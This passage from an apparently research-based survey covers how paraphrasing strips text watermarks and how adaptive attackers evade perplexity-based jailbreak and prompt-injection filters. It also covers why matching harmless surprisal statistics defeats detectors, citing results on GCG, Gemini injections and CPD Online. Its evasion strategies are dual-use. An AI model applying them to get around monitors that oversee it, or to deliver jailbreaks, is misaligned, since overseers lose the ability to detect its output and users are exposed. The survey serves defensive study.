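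Small remnants become detectable in a long enough text. If green tokens are a fraction $\varepsilon$ more common than chance, the expected z-score reaches a threshold $z$ at a length of

$$T = \frac{z^2(1-\gamma)}{\varepsilon^2\gamma}$$

The 200-token text with 60 scattered replacements had 24% more green tokens than chance and fell just short of the threshold. A text of about 280 tokens with the same excess would reach it. Halving the excess would quadruple the required length to about 1,130 tokens, so a rewriter may find it much easier to hide a short review or message than a long report.

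Newer paraphrasers remove more of the watermark. *SAMark* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on whole passages rewritten by GPT-4.1-mini, either in the ordinary way or while avoiding the original wording. The table shows the percentage of texts by the open model Mistral-Small-3.1 that each detector caught at a 1% false-positive rate. BookSum is a collection based on books, and C4 is one of web pages.

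| Watermark | Collection | Unaltered | Ordinary rewrite | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | BookSum | 100.0 | 64.0 | 34.4 |
| Green list | C4 | 100.0 | 77.7 | 29.0 |
| SynthID-Text | BookSum | 99.8 | 23.8 | 10.4 |
| SynthID-Text | C4 | 99.2 | 44.1 | 25.1 |
| SAMark | BookSum | 98.0 | 90.5 | 88.1 |
| SAMark | C4 | 94.5 | 78.6 | 76.8 |

SynthID-Text's longer context probably explains part of its larger losses. The green list also biases the model's choices more strongly, and a language model ranked green-list text below SynthID-Text output for writing quality.

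SAMark, which Huo and colleagues designed, marks the meaning of sentences. It generates up to 64 versions of each sentence and chooses among those whose meaning falls in a favoured region. A reworded or relocated sentence usually stays in that region, so the pattern survives. The method requires the model to generate about 47 tokens for every one it keeps. None of these rewrites used feedback from a detector, so a guided rewriter might do better against all three schemes.

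Paraphrase also badly weakened SynthID-Text in other tests, though by different amounts. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) cites WaterPark, a 2025 benchmark in which moderate paraphrasing cut SynthID-Text's detection rate from 99.8% to 49.8%. In Tamim and Khan's own experiment, 58 of 59 paraphrases of detected passages lost the watermark. However, their detector had recognised only 6 of the 30 original passages, so the paraphrases came from very few texts, and the watermark was already weak in that set-up.

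These figures come from open-source versions of SynthID-Text. Google's own detector gives outsiders only a yes-or-no answer, according to *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025), so researchers can't easily measure how close a rewritten Gemini text is to the threshold.

### The argument that no watermark can be strong

Better schemes may survive more paraphrasing, but Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that none can withstand a determined rewriter. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with realistic computing power can't remove it without making the text significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive particular kinds of change, such as light editing. Zhang and colleagues prove that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold:

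- The attacker can tell whether a changed text is still as good a response to the prompt as the original.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a manageable number of them can lead from one good response to practically any other.

The proof starts from the requirement that a detector rarely flag text written without the key, which means that watermarked responses must be a small share of all the good ones. An attacker who keeps making small changes, and rejects any that lower the quality, moves randomly among the good responses. Eventually the text has almost no connection to its starting point, and so none to the key. The detector then flags it about as often as unmarked text. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the attacker succeeds about 99% of the time.

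The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the scheme. The final text doesn't have to keep the original's meaning either. A student, for example, only needs another essay that would get the same grade. When Zhang and colleagues tried this attack on text from Llama-2-7B, the average z-score of the green-list watermark fell from 6.2 to 1.6. In comparisons by GPT-4, the altered texts scored only slightly worse than the originals, averaging −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1.

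The second assumption is more doubtful. Good responses might fall into separate groups that small changes can't connect, or moving between them might take too many changes to be practical. Zhang and colleagues argue that real text usually meets this assumption, but they don't prove it. It clearly fails when a prompt has only one correct answer, but such a prompt leaves no room for a watermark either. The first assumption is easier to accept for a school essay than for a long technical document, where an attacker could introduce a serious error without noticing. Weak watermarks remain useful where nobody is trying to remove them, for instance to keep machine-written text out of training data.

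### What carries over to surprisal monitors

Rewriting can defeat both watermarks and surprisal monitors because it replaces the tokens that carry the evidence. The impossibility proof for watermarks is harder to apply to surprisal monitors, because it depends on a random key that ensures most good responses go unflagged. If nearly every good version of an official letter is predictable, an attacker could keep making random changes indefinitely without escaping a low-surprisal monitor. But an attacker with a copy of the scoring model doesn't need to make changes at random, because they can see which ones raise the surprisal score.

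Longer texts also help both kinds of detector, but they help watermark detectors more. Anyone writing without the key should hit the green list at a known rate, so in a long enough text even a tiny excess is convincing evidence of a watermark. Human writers have no single rate of surprisal. A ten-page official letter may be as predictable as a one-page letter, and the extra pages only make the measurement more precise. If a paraphrase has already moved a text into the human range, more text of the same kind won't move it out. In the 2023 reliability tests, DetectGPT gained little from longer texts after they had been altered.

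A surprisal monitor with an open scoring model also has no equivalent of a watermark's secret key. With a watermark, outsiders may struggle even to establish that it exists. Anthropic has included a watermark in the Claude models it has launched since August 2, 2026, and *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) reports that it is a version of SynthID-Text with undisclosed settings. Desyatirikov ran a published test for hidden watermarks on one of these models in ten configurations, none of which detected the watermark. A redesigned test found a pattern, but the model had refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals were uneven enough to make the result inconclusive under his own rules.

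The secrecy is useful only if the company that runs the generator watermarks its output. A writer can use an open model without a watermark, or use such a model to paraphrase watermarked text. A surprisal monitor can score the result in either case because it needs only the text and a scoring model.

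## How filters for surprising prompts fare when attackers adapt

Attempts to evade high-perplexity filters are the best-studied case of people deliberately changing a text's perplexity to get past a test. These filters usually screen chatbot inputs for prompts too strange to be ordinary requests. A writer who adds surprising phrasing to evade a monitor that flags predictable text may trigger one of these filters instead.

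### Gibberish at the end of a prompt

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an algorithm published in 2023, searches for a string of tokens to add to the end of a harmful request so that a chatbot is more likely to answer it. The string usually looks like gibberish. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GCG to produce 1,407 prompts and scored them with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, or a mean surprisal above 6.9 nats per token.

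Some harmless prompts score even higher than the attacks, which is a problem for the filter. Alon and Kamfonas collected about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources, and a few had perplexities ten times as high as the attacks did. Many of these were very short, and in a prompt of two or three words, one rare word is enough to produce a very high average. Others contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

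The attacks were long, because each consisted of a complete request plus a string, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test data. The published scores imply no more than two or three false alarms among about 26,000 ordinary prompts. A plain perplexity threshold of 1,000 did worse, with an F2 score of 91.6% compared with the classifier's 99.1%. (F2 is like F1 but gives more weight to missed attacks than to false alarms.)

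The same classifier caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreak prompts in the test data, which read like ordinary text and had ordinary perplexities. Alon and Kamfonas also ran GCG with its default settings, so nothing in the search favoured strings with low perplexity.

### Windowed perplexity and the first adaptive test

A filter that averages surprisal over the whole prompt can miss a string of gibberish in a long prompt. Suppose an 80-token request has a mean surprisal of 3 nats and is followed by a 20-token string of gibberish with a mean of 9. The whole prompt averages 4.2 nats, so a filter with a threshold of 5 would let it through.

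A windowed filter divides the prompt into stretches of $w$ tokens and uses the mean surprisal of the most surprising stretch:

$$\text{score} = \max_j \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i \in \text{window } j} s_i$$

With ten-token windows, the string fills two windows that average 9 nats, and the filter flags the prompt. But the filter is also more likely to flag a harmless prompt the longer it is, because any one of its windows can exceed the threshold. If each harmless window has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the filter flags 2% of harmless prompts with 20 windows and 18% of those with 200.

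Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both kinds of filter on GCG attacks against five open chatbots. They set each threshold at the highest score among a set of plain harmful requests, so the filters left those requests for the chatbot to refuse and flagged only prompts that scored higher. Both filters caught practically every attack, but the whole-prompt filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed filter 9%. With Guanaco as the scoring model, the windowed filter flagged 16%. The researchers considered losing about one in ten harmless requests unacceptable, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them.

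They then tested an attacker who knew about the filter by changing the search to reward low perplexity as well as a harmful answer. The resulting strings could pass the whole-prompt filter almost every time, but only about a fifth passed the windowed filter. By that point, the attack worked no better than the harmful request alone. When the search put even more weight on low perplexity, the attack became useless.

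Jain and colleagues attributed the filter's apparent success to the weakness of the search algorithm. An attacker who alters an image can change each pixel by a tiny amount, but a search over text has to replace whole tokens, and a replacement that lowers the perplexity may also spoil the attack. The researchers also limited the attacker to the computing budget of the original GCG attack, 513,000 model evaluations, and warned that a stronger algorithm might do better.

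Their own tests hinted at this. Changing only the length of the string raised the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%, and the average success rate from 32% to 52%.

### The Purple Problem

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) broke a whole-prompt filter without using a better search algorithm. In place of harmful content, they banned the chatbot from writing the word "purple", so there could be no dispute about what counted as a harmful answer. They trained three open models to avoid the word, added a perplexity filter, and measured how often the combination kept "purple" out of the answer.

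| Model | Ordinary questions | GCG strings | Inputs adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Vicuna | 100% | 100% | 6.7% |
| Llama-2-chat | 100% | 100% | 24.2% |

Almost all the adapted inputs had a lower perplexity than any of the natural prompts. They still contained strings of gibberish, but the average over the whole input was low. Jain and colleagues had tried to use GCG to find tokens that were both predictable and effective, and it had failed. An attacker doesn't need such tokens to evade a whole-prompt filter, because the filter limits only the average perplexity of the input. GCG's failure was therefore weak evidence that the filter was hard to evade.

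Kim and colleagues did not test a windowed filter, which would still have scored the gibberish on its own. But other algorithms have since made progress where GCG failed, at finding attacks that are both readable and effective. AutoDAN, for example, chooses each new token for both qualities, according to *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026). The perplexities of such attacks overlap with those of ordinary prompts.

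A monitor that flagged low surprisal, using the same scoring model, could have caught most of Kim and colleagues' adapted inputs, because inputs that are more predictable than every natural prompt are also unusual. Their conclusion that no classifier based on perplexity or length could stop these inputs is therefore too strong. An attacker who expected monitors to flag both very high and very low surprisal would presumably aim for surprisal between the two thresholds.

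Attackers can also adapt documents to evade these filters. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 100 clean documents and 100 malicious ones written to influence AI systems that look up information. The malicious documents originally had higher perplexities. A simple change that kept their meaning lowered their perplexities to the range typical of fluent or repetitive text, where a high-perplexity filter would miss them.

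### Attacks that people can read

A filter for surprising text can fail even against an unsophisticated attacker if the attack is already fluent. Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini models show the difference between readable and unreadable attacks most clearly. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied instructions hidden in material that a chatbot reads for its user, such as an email. The hidden text is meant to make the chatbot send private information, such as a passport number, to the attacker.

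Three automated methods generated these texts. Beam Search produces random-looking tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP produce ordinary language. The table shows how many of the texts a perplexity filter caught on two versions of Gemini 1.5, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Method | Text | Caught, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Caught, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | Unreadable | 75% | 69% |
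| Actor Critic | Readable | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | Readable | 0% | 0% |

On Gemini 2.0, the filter did little even against unreadable text. The next table shows the success rate of the best text from each method, where success means the attack worked and the filter did not flag it. For the adaptive tests, Shi and colleagues ran each method against the model with the filter in place.

| Method | No filter | Filter, attack not adapted | Filter, attack adapted |
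|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| TAP | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

A filter can catch most unreadable texts and still fail to stop an attacker, who needs only one to get through. If a filter misses a quarter of texts at random, an attacker who tries ten has a 94% chance of getting at least one past it. The attacker can then send that text to many people.

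Adapting to the filter made two of the three methods less successful. Shi and colleagues suspect that the filter gave the search poor feedback, so the search found worse texts than it would have without the filter. This doesn't make the filter more secure, since an attacker can write texts against the unprotected model and then use them on the filtered one. With Beam Search and TAP, this approach succeeds more than 97% of the time.

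A check that compared the chatbot's proposed action with the user's request, ignoring the wording of the email, did much better. None of the three adapted methods succeeded against it more than 3% of the time.

Prompts that people share online can also pass a perplexity filter without any changes. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub. Many of them used role play or fictional scenarios. The researchers tried them on six open models and scored them with a windowed perplexity filter at five thresholds, which produced 3,000 records. The perplexity alarm never went off, although 346 of the records were successful jailbreaks. (A separate rule based on token ratios filtered out another 803 records.)

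The 3,000 records are weaker evidence than they seem because they come from the same 100 prompts, and a prompt that passes the strictest threshold also passes the other four. With no alarms on 100 independent prompts, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 3%, but a filter that catches at most a few percent of common jailbreaks is of little use against them. The successes were also concentrated in two of the models, Granite 4.1 and Phi-4, so the total depends heavily on which chatbots the researchers chose.

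Pratap and colleagues argue that no threshold would help, because their jailbreaks were at least as predictable as harmless prompts. They did not measure how often the filter flags harmless prompts, so their data don't show how many more a stricter threshold would flag. But their results are consistent with the original designers' earlier finding that the filter missed human-written attacks.

Attacks on AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, show the same pattern. In *Stop Fixating on Prompts* (2026), adding a perplexity filter changed the success of a readable attack by less than one percentage point on each of six measures.

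Malicious text is sometimes more predictable than clean text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) used Llama-2-7B to score documents written to make a question-answering system give poor answers. A filter that flagged high-perplexity documents had an AUROC of 0.76 on one collection, 0.55 on another, and 0.20 on a third, which consisted of financial texts. In the financial collection, the malicious documents had a mean perplexity of 11.4, compared with 20.1 for the clean ones.

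If the test were reversed to flag low-surprisal text, it would reach an AUROC of 0.80 on the financial texts but do worse than chance on the other two collections. The paper also warns that flagging predictable documents would penalise the most reliable legitimate passages.

### Adding up small changes

Fluent attacks may still leave a trace that averages and single windows don't pick up well. Alshaalan and Rodrigues noticed that strings added to harmful requests often raise the model's entropy slightly and keep it raised. Their detector, CPD Online (for "change-point detection"), adds up these small rises as it reads the prompt.

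It begins with the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a chatbot's operator places before every user's message. From the entropies there it computes the median, $\hat\mu_0$, and a measure of spread, $\hat\sigma_0$. It then expresses the entropy at each token of the user's message as a distance from that baseline, and keeps a running total:

$$Z_t = \frac{H_t - \hat\mu_0}{\hat\sigma_0}, \qquad W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

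The constant $k$, called the slack, slows the total's growth and is zero in the main tests. The alarm goes off when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long quiet stretch early on doesn't cancel out a later rise. This procedure, called CUSUM for "cumulative sum", dates from 1954.

Here is an invented example with a slack of zero and a threshold of 4:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
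|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompt, $Z_t$ | 0.5 | −1.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Running total, $W_t$ | 0.5 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Attack, $Z_t$ | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Running total, $W_t$ | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The harmless prompt has the largest single jump, but its total soon returns to zero. The attack never rises far above the baseline at any one token, yet it sets off the alarm at token 7. The total was last zero at token 2, so the detector estimates that the suspicious part starts at token 3. Alshaalan and Rodrigues's conference poster shows the total rising abruptly for GCG strings and gradually for fluent ones.

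They tested the detector on 1,012 attacks from five algorithms, four of which produce fairly fluent text, and on 1,012 harmless prompts. They chose the harmless prompts to match the perplexity distribution of attacks from three of the fluent algorithms. The table gives the AUROC for each scoring model. For the windowed filter, it shows the best window length for that model.

| Scoring model | Whole-prompt perplexity | Windowed perplexity | CPD Online |
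|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Whole-prompt perplexity performs close to chance, at 0.46, because the researchers chose the harmless prompts to make it do so. That figure therefore doesn't measure how the filter would perform on ordinary traffic, but it does show that token order holds information the overall average loses.

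The improvement comes mainly from the running total, not from entropy. With Llama-2-7B, the same procedure had an AUROC of 0.92 when it added up surprisal instead. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline, but someone building a surprisal monitor could use either measure.

CPD Online still produces many false alarms. In a smaller test where attacks and harmless prompts had matched perplexities, it caught 84% of attacks at the threshold with the best F1 score but flagged 29% of harmless prompts. A windowed filter caught 82% and flagged 37%. The gap was much wider when the researchers used harmless prompts with about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks: CPD Online flagged 18% of the harmless prompts, and the windowed filter flagged 99%. Even 18% would be too high for a filter that blocks prompts outright, so the researchers propose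 using CPD Online to decide which prompts to send to a slower safety classifier.

Long prompts may also be a problem. With a slack of zero, the running total for harmless text can drift upwards by chance. Suppose the $Z_t$ values are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 43.9, the value on the poster. A harmless prompt of 100 tokens would almost never reach the threshold, but about one in ten prompts of 500 tokens would, and nearly two in three of 2,000 tokens. Real entropies are not independent, so these figures are rough. A positive slack would reduce the drift, but in the researchers' tests a slack of 0.5 also lowered the AUROC, from 0.82 to 0.73 with Vicuna-7B.

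CPD Online's advantage over windows also shrank on unfamiliar attacks. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues left one family of attacks out while setting the threshold and then tested on that family, CPD Online's average F1 score was between 0.45 and 0.49, depending on how many families they included. The best windows scored between 0.47 and 0.51.

The researchers did not test CPD Online against an attacker who knew about it. Some attacks in the benchmark were adapted to other defences, since the fluent algorithms are designed to produce text with low perplexity and some GCG strings are designed to deceive a safety classifier called LLaMA Guard. The researchers warn that an adversary may try to keep the change in entropy small. If a string kept the entropy at or below the baseline on average, the running total would grow little. Nobody has shown whether such a string could still make a chatbot comply.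 If one search algorithm failed to find one, that would not settle the question, just as GCG's failure did not.

A running total is also unreliable if the scores it adds up are inaccurate. Pratap and colleagues totaled scores for harmfulness, instead of surprisal, in conversations where the attacker spread a harmful request over four messages. Their monitor caught 12% of the successful jailbreaks and raised false alarms on 15% of the other conversations. Each message seemed harmless by itself, so the total did not rise steadily.

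### How much surprise a high-perplexity filter allows

A writer can often escape a low-surprisal monitor without coming close to triggering a high-perplexity filter. The eleven odd words in the earlier 200-token example raised its perplexity only to about 12, far below Alon and Kamfonas's threshold of 1,000, and even a ten-token window containing one of those words would stay far below that threshold. Builders have to set these thresholds high because some ordinary prompts are very surprising, so a text that is only slightly odd passes easily.

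The filter is a bigger obstacle for text that is odd throughout. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) compares successful attack prompts found by random search with more natural ones written with a language model's help. Its filter measures perplexity per character, with thresholds based on 735 real user prompts. At a 1% false-positive rate, the filter flagged every random-search prompt and 68% of the more natural ones. At 5%, it flagged 94% of the more natural ones. Two classifiers designed to recognise unsafe or manipulative prompts caught only 16% and 10% of the same prompts. The more natural prompts were closer to ordinary language than random strings are, but still much less fluent than the jailbreaks that Pratap and colleagues collected.

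Very surprising text may also fail to do what the attacker wants. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) measured the perplexity of prompts and the chatbot's answers as an automated attacker learned to write better prompts. Answers with very high perplexity almost always received low scores for harmfulness, because they were incoherent or off the subject. The prompt's perplexity mattered less, and some strange prompts succeeded as long as the answer was fluent. Extremely surprising answers may therefore pose little problem for a monitor that checks the chatbot's output, since a harmful answer usually has to make sense to be useful.

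## Matching the statistics of harmless text, and what it costs

Text that is neither very predictable nor very surprising passes both a low-surprisal monitor and a high-perplexity filter, so the safest strategy for an evader is to match the surprisal of ordinary harmless writing. This is easy if the monitor checks only the average, and guided rewriting has already brought machine text close to the mean perplexity of human text. It is harder if the monitor also checks how surprisal varies, the order of the values and whether they follow a rhythm.

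### Variance, order and rhythm

The mean is a single number, while DivEye uses nine features and SurpMark uses a table. With seven levels of surprisal, SurpMark's table has 49 entries, of which 42 can vary freely because each row adds up to 1. A writer can't adjust the entries one at a time, since changing a word also changes the surprisal of the words after it. But harmless texts differ a lot from one another, so the writer only needs values within their range.

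SurpMark's table covers only the steps from one token to the next, but human writing also has longer patterns. Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2025), in *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours*, looked for regular rises and falls in texts in English, Spanish, German, Dutch, Basque and Brazilian Portuguese. They modelled the surprisal at position $t$ as a sum of waves:

$$s_t \approx \beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\beta_{1,k}\sin\left(\frac{2\pi k t}{U_t}\right) + \beta_{2,k}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k t}{U_t}\right)\right]$$

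$U_t$ is the length of the sentence, paragraph or smaller unit that contains the token, so the first wave completes one cycle per unit. The $\beta$ values set the height of each wave. The researchers found periodic patterns in all six languages, and these were clearest when the waves followed elementary discourse units, which are roughly the clauses that make up an argument or story.

Ou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying the Periodicity of Information in Natural Language*, built a test for whether surprisal repeats at regular intervals within a single document. The test measures how strongly surprisal repeats at each possible interval, both in the document and in 100 shuffled copies. It keeps an interval only if the repetition is stronger than the strongest found in about 90 of the copies. It then compares the surprisal sequence with a shifted copy of itself and discards intervals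 at which the two don't line up.

The test found a rhythm in 30.1% of fake BBC news articles by LLaMA-3-70B and in 14.8% of real ones. Some of the fake articles repeated phrases or whole sentences, which also creates a rhythm. Judging by a sample of 150 articles, excluding those articles would lower the 30.1% only to 27.9%. Ou and colleagues suggest that language models also tend to give successive paragraphs a similar structure.

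A monitor that relied on this test would miss 70% of the machine-written articles and flag 15% of the real ones. The real articles are also easy to match on this feature, at least in principle, because 85% of them had no significant rhythm and a writer would only have to avoid a regular one. The share of texts with a significant rhythm also depends on the kind of text. It was 5% for Wall Street Journal articles and 26% for 50 formal Chinese texts. Ou and colleagues warn that people writing in a second language may also produce unusually regular text.

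Neither study tested a writer trying to imitate human rhythm. Matching many features at once is probably difficult for today's rewriting tools, but the Purple Problem illustrates that one method's failure is weak evidence that a better method would also fail.

### The limit on any detector

Suppose a writer could match every feature, including ones that nobody has thought of measuring. To work out what a monitor could still do, we need a measure of how much two kinds of text differ overall. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two kinds give to any event $E$:

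$$\text{TV}(M, H) = \max_E \left| P_M(E) - P_H(E) \right|$$

Here $M$ stands for the target texts and $H$ for the harmless ones. An event is any set of texts, such as all those with a mean surprisal below 2 nats. TV is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

Here is an invented example in which every text is plain, mixed or vivid.

| Kind of text | Share of target texts | Share of harmless texts |
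|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 50% |
| Mixed | 20% | 30% |
| Vivid | 10% | 20% |

The largest difference is 20 percentage points, for plain texts, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2. A monitor that flags plain texts has a true-positive rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 50%, and no other rule gives a larger difference between the two rates.

Sadasivan and colleagues used this fact to derive a limit on the AUROC. At any threshold, the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV, and it can't go above 1. On a graph of the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, the best conceivable curve starts at a height of TV, climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and then stays there. The AUROC is the area under the curve. The area above it is a triangle with two sides of length $1 - \text{TV}$, so

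$$\text{AUROC} \leq 1 - \frac{(1-\text{TV})^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

With a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The next table gives the limit for other TV values and the highest possible true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| TV | Highest AUROC | Highest true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
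| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

The last column matters more in practice. Even if half of the difference between the two kinds of text remains, no monitor can catch much more than half of the targets at a strict threshold. The best possible monitor may fall short of these limits. In the example with plain, mixed and vivid texts, its AUROC is only about 0.61.

Sadasivan and colleagues were considering authorship, where a person and a machine might write exactly the same sentence. Harm is different, because working instructions for a crime are dangerous whoever writes them. Harmful and harmless texts therefore overlap very little, and a monitor that used their meaning could usually tell them apart. A surprisal monitor uses only a list of numbers, and a dangerous text and an innocent one can produce very similar lists. If a writer matched the surprisal sequences of harmless text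 completely, no monitor could do better than chance using those sequences alone.

### Why present monitors may be far from the limit

The bound shows what follows if TV is small, but not that TV is small for any real generator. TV can't be measured directly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>470</sup> possible texts of 100 tokens, and no collection could show how often each occurs.

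Sadasivan and colleagues offer two pieces of indirect evidence that TV shrinks as models improve. They trained small neural networks on artificial sequences of three tokens, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and found that larger networks came closer to the true distribution. They also compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with web text, after sorting the tokens into five groups and keeping only the group labels. TV again fell as the models grew. But replacing tokens with group labels discards most of the differences between texts, so a small TV between the labels doesn't show that the original texts are hard to tell apart.

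The argument also assumes that better models imitate human text more closely. This is reasonable for a model trained only to predict text, but less obvious for a chatbot, which is trained further to be helpful and may write in ways that few people do.

Detection results can give a minimum for TV if we turn the bound around:

$$\text{TV} \geq 1 - \sqrt{2(1 - \text{AUROC})}$$

SurpMark's average AUROC of 0.81 on text from GPT-5-chat implies an average TV of at least 0.38, so the surprisal sequences still held plenty of usable information. Mean log-likelihood and Binoculars did no better than chance on the same texts because of what they measured.

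The bound also assumes that the monitor has only a single text. The store of past outputs used by Krishna and colleagues provides information that isn't in the text, so it undermines the pessimistic conclusion but doesn't refute the mathematics, although they write that it "directly contradicts" the impossibility result.

### Many texts from one source

A monitor may also have several texts from the same source, such as the posts of one social media account. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, argue that this makes detection possible unless the two kinds of text are exactly alike. If the texts are independent, the TV between whole collections of $n$ texts approaches 1 exponentially:

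$$\text{TV}_n \approx 1 - e^{-nI}$$

$I$ is the Chernoff information, a measure of how different the two kinds of text are. The number of texts needed to reach a given AUROC is of the order of

$$n \sim \frac{1}{\text{TV}^2}\ln\left(\frac{1}{1-\text{AUROC}}\right)$$

where TV is the distance for a single text. Halving it quadruples the number of texts needed.

In the example above, 70% of target texts and 50% of harmless texts are plain. Suppose a monitor flags an account if at least 60% of its texts are plain.

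| Texts per account | Target accounts flagged | Harmless accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% |
| 25 | 90% | 21% |
| 100 | 99% | 3% |

The monitor is almost useless on one text and quite good on a hundred.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, using GPT-2 to write the machine versions. A simple classifier based on word counts scored an AUROC of 0.73 when given one text and 0.97 when given two from the same source. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a second independent text should have raised the AUROC only to about 0.81, so something else in the set-up probably contributed. In a separate test, paraphrasing lowered the performance of OpenAI's RoBERTa-Large detector by about 15%, but longer texts still improved detection.

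The main weakness of the argument is that it ignores how consistent people are. An official who writes plain letters will write them every day, but the calculation treats each harmless account as a random sample of all harmless writing. If half of harmless writers always wrote plainly and the other half never did, a single harmless text would still have a 50% chance of being plain, as in the example. But the monitor would flag half of the harmless accounts however many texts it had, and extra texts would only make it assign higher confidence to those false flags.

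Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to texts that depend on one another and find that the monitor then needs more texts. But they assume that the texts fall into groups that are independent, as paragraphs on different topics might be. A personal style would violate this assumption because it would connect all the groups.

An evader can also limit how much text a monitor can link together. A spammer can spread messages over many accounts, and a student may hand in only one essay. Ghosal and colleagues point out that the amount of text available from one source depends on the application.

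### Good words in spam

Imitating the statistics of harmless material is an old tactic in computer security. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied spammers who add words typical of legitimate email. The study used two common kinds of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Both filters add up a weight for each word, so enough harmless words can outweigh the suspicious ones. Similarly, a few surprising words can raise a text's average surprisal.

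Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Adding common English words worked, but a spammer would have needed about 850 to 2,100 of them. Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through, estimated from the filters' weights.

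| Test messages sent to the filter | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 words | 149 words |
| About 3,000 to 4,300 | 59 words | 20 words |
| About 62,000 to 69,000 | 29 words | 9 words |

Accuracy on ordinary mail was a poor guide to how well the filters resisted attack. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter when nobody was attacking it, but a spammer who could test messages could beat it more easily.

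Whether sending tens of thousands of test messages is worthwhile depends on how much the evader stands to gain. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 tests reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. An evader who has a copy of a surprisal monitor's scoring model can run tests with almost no effort or expense.

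Retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. The attacks had cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63% and nearly 100%. After the researchers retrained both filters on altered spam, they blocked about as much as they had before the attacks. However, the attacks tested after retraining used the same word lists, and a real spammer would look for new ones.

A monitor with a fixed scoring model and a single threshold can't recover in this way, because it doesn't learn which words an evader favours. A classifier trained on several features of surprisal is more likely to recover.

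### Malware that looks like ordinary code

Malware writers have faced the opposite test, which flags data for being too unpredictable. They often "pack" their programs, storing the code in compressed or encrypted form and restoring it when the program runs. Antivirus tools have long looked for packing by measuring a file's entropy, which here means how evenly the file uses the 256 possible byte values, on a scale from 0 to 8 bits. Encrypted data scores close to 8 and ordinary program code about 6.2, and several tools treat anything above 7 as packed.

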